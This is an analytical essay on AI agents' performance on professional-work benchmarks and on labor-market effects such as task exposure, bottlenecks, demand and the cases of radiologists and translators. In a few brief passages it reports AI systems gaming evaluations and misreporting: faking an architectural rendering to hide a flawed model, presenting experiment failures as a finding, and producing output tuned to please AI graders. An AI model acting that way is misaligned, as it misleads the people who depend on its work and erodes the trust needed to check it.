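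OpenAI has since built a harder internal version, GDPval v2, based on long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models OpenAI tested, 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. That is a substantial gain for models released ten weeks apart, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

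### The Remote Labor Index: paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, one of the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale Labs. The index contains 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The work includes architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps.

Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's finished work at least as good as a professional's. The rates below come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

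| Model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 of 240 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 of 240 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 35 of 218 |

Fable 5 was tested on fewer projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. Its success rate would have been 14.6% if it had failed all 22 missing projects, and about 24% if it had succeeded on all of them. Either way, the improvement over eight months is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by only five projects, so their order could easily be chance. Astra and two successors to Fable 5 have since come out, so 16.1% probably understates what the best agents could do by December 2026.

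The evaluators gave the agents a fair chance. Each agent had up to 24 hours of computing time per project, on a virtual machine with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D modeling and Audacity for sound. It worked in a harness that developers use every day, which the evaluators had extended so the agent could operate programs through their windows and menus. A second agent then criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it.

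A second freelancer of equal skill might score only a little over 50% on the same 240 projects, because evaluators would presumably prefer the original freelancer's work in many cases. Fable 5's 16.1% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%, but even that is far higher. On a ring design project, Fable 5's work was clearly better than earlier models' but looked unprofessional up close.

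The team also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI judges. The judges ranked the models in the right order but scored them far too high, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times its real rate and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, which would put both at around 20%. On an architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show remained flawed. A judge could catch this only by opening the model in the right software and inspecting its shape. Current agents are worst at operating software like that, so an AI that can't do the work may also be unable to tell whether another AI has done it.

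### How one model can score 39% and 2%

GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval, not far below an expert, but only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, or about 4 of 240 projects. The 1.7% figure comes from a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026). In both tests, human graders compared GPT-5's work with a professional's, so the scoring can't explain much of the difference.

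A simple calculation can. Suppose a project has five requirements, and failing any one of them ruins it. An agent has the necessary expert knowledge 90% of the time, but finds the right context 60% of the time, understands the client 60% of the time, manages the software 50% of the time and catches its own mistakes 60% of the time. If these are independent, its chance of success is

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \approx 0.10$$

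If the same agent is given a task with all the context, a precise brief and no unusual software, it has to supply only the expert knowledge and the checking. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

In this example, raising the agent's expert knowledge from 90% to 99% would lift its success rate on the full project from 10% to only 11%. Raising its skill with software from 50% to 90% would lift it to 17%. So a model can improve greatly on expert exams while barely improving at real projects, and later improve quickly at projects without learning anything new about the subject.

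The invented percentages oversimplify, since requirements overlap and a client may forgive a small mistake. But the comment's breakdown of the real failures is consistent with the idea. In 45.6% of them the agent delivered work below professional standard, and in 35.7% the files were incomplete or malformed, which an exam wouldn't detect.

### Epoch's own work

Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, the research group which created FrontierMath, tested AI on tasks their organization does regularly, in a project called the Epoch Automation Reports. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. In an earlier trial, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over tasks from his own job, and the AI failed all of them.

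Epoch scores each result with a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first among six models, meeting 65% of the items on average. Epoch would consider a task fit for automation only if the model met all of them.

The 65% score measures how much of the required quality was there, while the 100% standard tests whether Epoch could use the work as it stood. If a research plan has 20 requirements and the model meets 13, it scores 65%, but somebody still has to find and fix the seven faults. If an employee had submitted the results of the October trial, every one would have been sent back for revision or thrown out.

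The remaining items may be the hard ones, so 65% also does not mean that the models are about two thirds of the way to automation. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly reported these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, but produced a crowded chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

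In November Hong tested six models again, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for an employee.

This is limited evidence, partly because Epoch is one small organization whose staff both chose the tasks and set the standard. People's first drafts often need revision too, so an agent whose first attempt falls short isn't necessarily worse than a new employee, who would get comments and try again. Epoch also removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing mastered tasks, average scores could stay well below 100% even as AI takes over more of the original list.

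### Partial credit

AI companies often quote three other benchmarks as evidence that their models can do office work. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer, Agents' Last Exam consists of multi-step professional assignments, and AutomationBench covers business workflows. OpenAI published scores on all three when it launched Astra.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
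|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

The first two rows look similar to Epoch's 65%, and for a similar reason, since both benchmarks give partial credit. A model that completes seven of ten steps and then gets stuck could earn most of the marks but leave its user with an unfinished job. Astra also needed about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, down from 75 for Sol, which helps anyone waiting for the result but doesn't affect the score.

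Progress has been fastest on AutomationBench. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% and Fable 5.2 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5, which has the best result on the Remote Labor Index, had scored only 17.4% on AutomationBench. If skill at AutomationBench's business workflows carries over to the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, scores on that index should also rise sharply.

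OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of Fable's cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a different model had filled in for Fable. OpenAI also ran Fable at its maximum effort setting and GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower one, which must account for some of the difference in cost.

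A stricter scoring rule can make the results more useful to an employer. According to IBTimes UK, the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA gives a piece of work zero on its main measure for one serious factual mistake, such as citing a source that doesn't exist. On AA-AnalystAgent, which uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. That score would give someone using the model for similar analysis a fair idea of how often to expect problems.

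Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing their fields by share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that the best models will matter most in a few valuable fields, so their own benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is a poor test of AGI, though it may be useful for tracking the most advanced models. Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work, and real estate is part of the economy even if Fable 5.2 is too expensive to use there.

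### Large projects that succeeded

Some of Fable 5.2's achievements seem hard to reconcile with its failure at Epoch. An Anthropic engineer asked it to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times, it coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code continuously for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen. Mollick asked Fable for the most impressive thing it could make for readers of One Useful Thing. From that one request, it made a film in code, with a twist ending. Mollick thought the film was at the level of a human expert.

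These are real examples of autonomy, and eight days is much longer than any task in METR's set. But both requests left Fable free to decide most of the details. An operating system that starts up and saves files would satisfy almost any reading of the request, and nobody had a particular film in mind. By contrast, Epoch wanted a chart in Epoch's style, and a freelancer's client wants a ring that matches the brief. Doing something impressive may in this respect be easier than doing exactly what someone needs, especially when they haven't fully explained it.

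Anthropic and Mollick also chose which results to describe. We can't tell from one working operating system how many attempts would fail. Measuring that requires a fixed set of tasks or a record of everything people asked for.

### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI has such a record, because its researchers give coding agents thousands of tasks. It used an AI classifier to review their sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The September analysis left out cases where the outcome was unclear. For the November analysis, OpenAI updated the method and reported how often agents succeeded without human intervention. That rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

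The kind of work matters as much as its length. The following figures cover August 1 to October 18. The lowest, the highest, and the figure for launching training runs come directly from OpenAI. The other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% |
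| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Across broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). It is a little surprising that coding came last, given how well these models do on coding benchmarks. One likely reason is that code for serving models has to fit into a huge existing system that few people fully understand, while benchmarks usually involve a smaller one.

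EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) stresses OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The effect could be large. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving code. If monitoring made up a fifth of its work in March and two fifths in October, and serving code made up the rest, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agent.

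The figures could also understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving them longer and higher-level tasks over time, and these tasks may have become harder in ways that an estimate of their length doesn't capture. In any case, the 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and only a tiny part of that work was high-level planning. The agents' success rate on all of OpenAI's research would presumably be lower.

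AI judges gave freelance work far too much credit, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. OpenAI's classifier has an advantage because it can often detect whether an experiment ran or whether the researcher complained. But TechRadar reports that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that are laborious for people to correct, and the classifier might miss any that nobody noticed before the session ended.

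An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. At a 46% success rate, delegating the task saves time on average as long as checking the agent's work takes less than 46% of three hours, or about 83 minutes. OpenAI's researchers evidently find delegation worthwhile. In October each of them used, on average, 5.7 eight-hour days of agent time per day, and more than two thirds of them typically had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of the day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, and people may answer such questions carelessly, but the result suggests that agents can be very valuable long before they can work unsupervised.

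Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% because it is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on the tasks that people delegated. A company that delegated only easy tasks could have a high success rate and a low share.

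### Checking Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Google DeepMind had published a chart like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the raw data would give, because Naam adjusted it for impossible or unclear tasks and for broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's time horizons imply much longer tasks, of roughly six hours for Google (41 times Naam's figure) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times).

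OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, so the rates for two task lengths are enough to draw it. If we take the middles of the two bands to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we get the following horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
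| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October figure in the last row agrees with Naam's. The match is partly luck, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and rounding in OpenAI's percentages could change either 80% horizon by about four minutes. But Naam's number is clearly about the right size.

It is less clear that the messiness of real work causes the 33-fold gap. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer to a project would need, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the same task could count as five hours for METR and half an hour for OpenAI. That would leave only about a threefold gap to explain, so much of Naam's gap may arise because the two estimates assume different workers. The difference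 still matters to employers of experts, because agents save those experts less time than METR's hours suggest.

Naam also argues that horizons inside OpenAI are growing much more slowly than the forecasts. A difference in units wouldn't affect this argument, because it would leave the growth rate unchanged. OpenAI's figures support the argument only at the 80% success level, where the horizon hardly moved, or doubled at most once under the least favorable rounding. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the 131 days that METR found on its benchmark.

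That pattern would make sense if agents became much better at some kinds of long task while still failing at certain short ones. An agent that can't navigate the code that serves OpenAI's models will fail at a 20-minute repair there as well as a four-hour one. The October agents were far more useful than the March ones to a researcher who checks everything, because they finished twice as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks. But a researcher who wanted to hand over work without checking it could trust them with little more than before, unless they were known to do that kind of work well.

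## From tasks to jobs

OpenAI's agents now finish many research tasks alone, but OpenAI still employs the researchers who assign them. A task is a single piece of work, such as fixing a bug or authorizing a drug refill. A job is a collection of tasks that an employer pays one person to do and be responsible for. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or do. Automation happens when a machine takes over a task from a person. Displacement happens when workers lose jobs, hours or openings because AI does the work.

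A task's exposure to AI does not necessarily lead to job losses, because every step in between can fail. In 2023, researchers rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed to AI. In a March 2026 study of AI and the labor market, Anthropic thought this rating seemed correct but had never observed its model Claude doing the task. If a clinic did automate refills, its staff might spend the extra time with patients, and nobody would lose work. Even an AI that could do every task on an occupation's official list might not be able to do the job, because such lists can leave out skills that competent workers use without noticing.

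### How researchers score exposure

The best-known exposure scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started with O*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks in about a thousand occupations. For each task, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 each labeled tasks E1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, E2 if it would take extra software built around the model, and E0 if neither would be enough.

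An occupation's score then depends on how much credit E2 tasks get. A job with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, scores 20% if only E1 counts and 60% if E2 counts in full. Eloundou and colleagues mainly gave E2 half credit, which would give this job a score of 40%. By that measure, 19% of US workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed, and 80% in occupations with at least a tenth exposed.

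Eloundou and colleagues didn't forecast how quickly employers would adopt AI, and their measure doesn't distinguish helping a worker from replacing one. Their raters knew a lot about language models but much less about most of the occupations. Some results also look odd. Barbers, for example, scored fairly high because the method ignored how important each task is to the job.

These scores describe the AI of early 2023, but researchers were still using them in 2026. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated the tasks again by having seven newer models judge what a 2026 agent could do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for court reporters, for example, fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The number of workers counted as exposed depended heavily on how much weight the ratings gave to software that nobody has built yet.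 The table shows how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The new scores are from a version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted toward actual use of Claude.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software or vision | 2023 scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Someone could therefore use the same 2023 labels to report that either 5.5 million or 74 million Americans have highly exposed jobs, so an honest headline would give the whole range. Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle which amount of credit is right, because it depends on how much unrealized potential one wants to count as exposure today.

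In its March report, Anthropic tried to measure what people actually do with AI. Its measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if a language model could speed it up, according to the 2023 ratings, and Claude does it often enough in work-related use. Uses get full weight when Claude does the task by itself and half when it assists a person. In computing and mathematics, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

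Observed exposure leaves out lawyers who use a specialized legal product instead of Claude, so it can understate even current use. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that observed and theoretical exposure complement each other, since one concerns what workers are doing with AI and the other what they could be doing. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), Claude users generally said that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure implied, but less than theoretical exposure did. They all used Claude regularly, so they may be more optimistic than most people in their occupations.

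A task can also count as covered when the AI often gets it wrong. In a sample from November 2025, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of conversations in Anthropic's consumer app, where users can correct it as they go, and in 49% of single requests sent by other software. Anthropic had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US productivity growth, but lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 after adjusting for failures (Anthropic, 2026).

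### When an employer can stop checking

Failures matter even more when an employer is considering replacing someone. Suppose a person does a task for $100, and an AI does it for $5 but succeeds only 80% of the time. The employer pays $20 to have a person check each result, and a person redoes the failures at the usual price. The expected cost is

$$5 + 20 + 0.2 \times 100 = 45$$

The AI saves $55 per task, but the worker stays, because somebody has to check the results and redo a fifth of them. If the employer drops the check and each undetected error costs $2,000, the expected cost is

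$$5 + 0.2 \times 2{,}000 = 405$$

That is about four times what the person costs. An unchecked AI is cheaper than the person only if it succeeds more than about 95% of the time.

Even at a 95% success rate, checking the AI's work saves money. Each task costs $105 on average without a check and $30 with one. The check costs $20 and turns a $2,000 error into a $100 repair, so an employer would need a success rate of almost 99% before it made sense to take people out of the process altogether.

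These thresholds assume that the person never makes mistakes and the check catches every error. If the person also made a $2,000 error 3% of the time, their cost would be $160 per task, and an unchecked AI would need a success rate of only about 92% to be cheaper. The price of the check also matters. If checking meant repeating most of the work and cost $80, the checked AI would cost $105 per task, and the employer might as well not use it.

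This is why impressive benchmark results aren't enough for companies to hand over control to AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May that Claude Mythos Preview's record time horizon wouldn't by itself persuade them. METR, which measured that horizon, gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a newcomer, the tasks are mostly software, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

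Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon passed eight hours in February 2026, so these cautions now apply to existing models. Longer horizons could make up for measuring tasks in newcomers' hours, since a system that can do two weeks of a newcomer's work might match an expert's day. They would be less informative about work with goals that no program can score, because most of what a manager or a nurse does is unlike even a long task with a clear goal.

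### Bottlenecks

Exposure scores add up tasks as if each mattered separately. In many jobs, one bad result can spoil the rest, much as the failure of a single rubber seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* points out that having 99% of its parts work did not make the shuttle 99% successful. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a theory of production that multiplies the quality of all the tasks together instead of adding them.

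*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. Suppose a job has four tasks and the worker does each at 80% quality, so the quality of the whole job is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An AI then takes over two of the tasks and also does them at 80%. With twice as much time for the other two, the worker raises their quality to 95%. The quality of the whole job is now 0.8² × 0.95², or 58%.

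This worker's remaining tasks have become more valuable, although an exposure score of 50% might suggest that the worker is half redundant. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, and that partial automation can raise workers' income. But if the AI did its two tasks at only 60% quality, overall quality would fall to 32%, and the employer would do better not to automate them.

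Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a similar idea for the whole economy. In its simplest form, their formula for total output Y is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Each Yᵢ is the amount of one task that gets done, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. Suppose σ is one half and the economy consists of ten tasks, all done in equal amounts. If machines could do five of them in unlimited quantities, total output would only double. If they could do nine, output would be ten times as high, limited by the one remaining task. Output would have no limit only if machines could do all ten.

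Most of the effect of automation therefore comes at the end, when the remaining tasks are automated. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that do matrix calculations very quickly while people still have to decide which calculation to do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of this reasoning about bottlenecks but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to happen much sooner.

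A bottleneck task protects workers only as long as they do it better or more cheaply than a machine. In the four-task job, the worker may be most valuable just before the AI learns the last task, and unnecessary soon afterwards. A rise in pay is therefore poor evidence that an occupation is safe from automation.

Employers can also redesign the work to remove the bottleneck. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a series of steps and let AI carry out several in a row, called a chain. Suppose an invoice goes through three steps, and a clerk is better than the AI at the middle one. Passing the invoice to the clerk and back takes time, and someone has to check the AI's work at each handover. The company may prefer to let the AI do all three steps and check only the final result, in which case the clerk loses the middle step despite being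 better at it. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, describes another possible reorganization, which keeps the most expert job but eliminates the junior role that was responsible for the automated task.

### How demand decides employment

In the cost example, using AI with human checking reduced the cost of human work per task from $100 to $40, with $20 for checking and an average of $20 for redoing failures. A company with ten workers doing these tasks could now produce the same amount with four. Whether the other six lose their jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* points to Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913, which greatly reduced the labor needed for each car. Employment in the industry didn't collapse, because far more people could then afford a car.

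The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the price falls in line with the cost, from $100 to $45, sales grow by a factor of (100/45)^ε.

| Elasticity (ε) | Sales compared with before | Workers needed (10 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 6 |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 9 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 times | 13 |
| 2 | 4.9 times | 20 |

Employment rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.15. A company with little competition might instead keep its price near $100. Its sales would then hardly grow, and it would need only about four workers.

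Demand for food, for example, has low elasticity because people can eat only so much. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that farm machinery replaced the vast majority of jobs in the economy while labor continued to thrive. As food became cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and workers found jobs making them. This is encouraging about machines that do one kind of work, but less so about AGI, which might be able to do the new jobs as well.

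### Displacement without AGI, and AGI without displacement

A machine doesn't have to be general to replace people. Software and simple machines replaced most elevator operators and typists, and nobody would call an automatic elevator intelligent. A more impressive example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which Fortune reported in November 2026 were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. If a full-time driver gives about 100 rides a week, those rides would take about 5,000 drivers, although some passengers might not have taken a taxi otherwise.

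Waymo's cars can't write a letter or plan a wedding, so they don't meet any of the main definitions of AGI. They can replace drivers because they are very reliable at one job. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Even so, on November 11 California barred the cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake, so it is reasonable to treat a fault in several of them as a possible fault in the whole fleet, though regulators wouldn't ban all human drivers because a few ignored a closure. A company that replaces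 many workers with one system takes on the same risk, even if the system's average record is excellent.

AGI may also arrive without displacing many workers, at least at first. An AI with all the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI, might still cost more to run than a worker's salary. The law might require a qualified person to sign off on its work, and an insurer might refuse to cover mistakes that nobody had checked for. Some customers would also prefer a person, perhaps as a therapist or a teacher for their children.

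Many of these obstacles could be temporary, since prices fall and governments change laws. They also matter less under definitions of AGI based on work. If AI passed Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test for half of all jobs, employers would by definition be willing to hire it for them, and it is hard to see how that could happen without displacing many workers. So AGI defined by mental abilities isn't sufficient for displacement, but AGI defined by the jobs employers would give it comes much closer.

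### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, because AI would be better at the job within five years. Hinton was right that AI would become good at reading images. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* reports that about three quarters of the 1,400 medical AI devices authorized in the United States by early 2026 were for radiology, and that some AI tools interpret images at least as well as qualified radiologists. But the number of radiologists is growing, and forecasters expect it to rise by at least another 26% over the next three decades.

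Bottlenecks explain part of this. Radiologists also have to relate an image to a patient's symptoms and history, decide what is urgent, and take responsibility for the decision. Checking the AI is another bottleneck. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told El Espectador that even an AI that is more reliable than an expert on average will make some mistakes that people wouldn't. So the radiologist has to check every result to find the few that are wrong. This resembles the $80 check, which takes so much work that the AI saves nothing.

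Spain has more radiologists than before, but demand for them has risen even faster, according to José Luis del Cura, a former president of the country's radiology society, quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*. He says AI has often increased the number of reports that other doctors request. Another Spanish radiologist, Álvaro Palazón, says AI creates more work than it saves, partly because of false alarms, such as mistaking a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumor. A third, Ángel Morales, says European law requires a radiologist to supervise the AI effectively.

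These radiologists are talking about their own jobs, but the growth in their numbers supports what they say. That growth doesn't prove that AI increased employment, because aging populations need more scans anyway. Radiologists are also about 35% more likely than other doctors to leave the workforce, according to an American College of Radiology figure in WXXI News' *Local radiologists see AI as a second set of eyes* (2026). Those departures would cause shortages with or without AI.

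Some evidence that people cite against Hinton is about a different occupation. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Mike Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has roughly 600 fewer radiologic technologists than expected for its size. Technologists operate the scanners and position patients, whereas Hinton's prediction was about the doctors who read the images. The shortage does suggest that faster image reading alone can't relieve a shortage of people to take the images.

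Radiologists could still lose income before they lose jobs. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg warns about AI that reads scans on its own, now that employers mostly pay breast radiologists by the amount of work they do. Mehr News' *پیش بینی آینده رادیولوژیستها باوجود هوش مصنوعی* describes three scenarios for 2035 by Jan Beger, Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten. In all three, AI does more of the routine reading and people keep clinical responsibility, but jobs and pay differ. The optimistic scenario assumes that demand for imaging will grow faster than the number of scans each radiologist can handle, the same condition that determined employment in the cost example.

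### Translators

Translators have less protection. They often work alone on a digital file, and many clients need only the finished text. The law usually doesn't require a qualified person to approve it. Anthropic found that translation is among the outputs that require the fewest decisions from Claude, because the original text largely determines the answer.

Narrow software was reducing demand for translators well before September's claims about AGI. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that, without machine translation, the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely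 to respond. Both findings predate the 2026 models, so they can't show how many translators have work now.

The cost of errors probably matters a lot in translation. If a mistake on a hotel menu costs the owner $20, an unchecked AI that succeeds 80% of the time costs $9 per menu, compared with $100 for a translator. A mistake in a contract or drug instructions could cost far more than $2,000, so those clients still have good reason to pay for a check. Translators already do some of this work by correcting a machine's draft, usually for less than they would charge to translate the whole text. They stay in the occupation but sell fewer hours per text, so they lose income unless the number of texts that need checking grows enough to compensate.

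## Forecasts of AGI and the employment record

Translators were losing work to software well before anyone at a leading AI company announced AGI, so a forecast of AGI is not the same as a forecast of job losses. Forecasts of AGI also differ by decades, and much of the difference comes from how each forecaster defines the term.

### One survey, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the fall of 2023. In it, 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for all tasks, but not until 2116 for all occupations.

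Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The averages reach a 10% chance in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. Counting from 2023, the date for occupations was 3.5 times as far away as the date for tasks at the 10% level and 3.9 times as far at the 50% level. When asked about occupations, respondents apparently imagined a much slower process from the start, rather than adding a fixed delay for a few jobs that are hard to automate.

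Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon at work may make full automation seem more remote than the phrase "every task" does. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the technology, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility.

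The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the probability that an event would happen by certain years, while the other half gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. For the question about tasks, people who gave probabilities put a 50% chance 34 years away, while people who gave years put it 17 years away, even though the event was defined identically for both groups.

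The survey is now better evidence about wording than about dates. Its respondents expected AI to need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, after three years. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own, as the last to be automated. They may still be right about other tasks, such as wiring a new house, which they put 17 years away.

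### Forecasts from 2026

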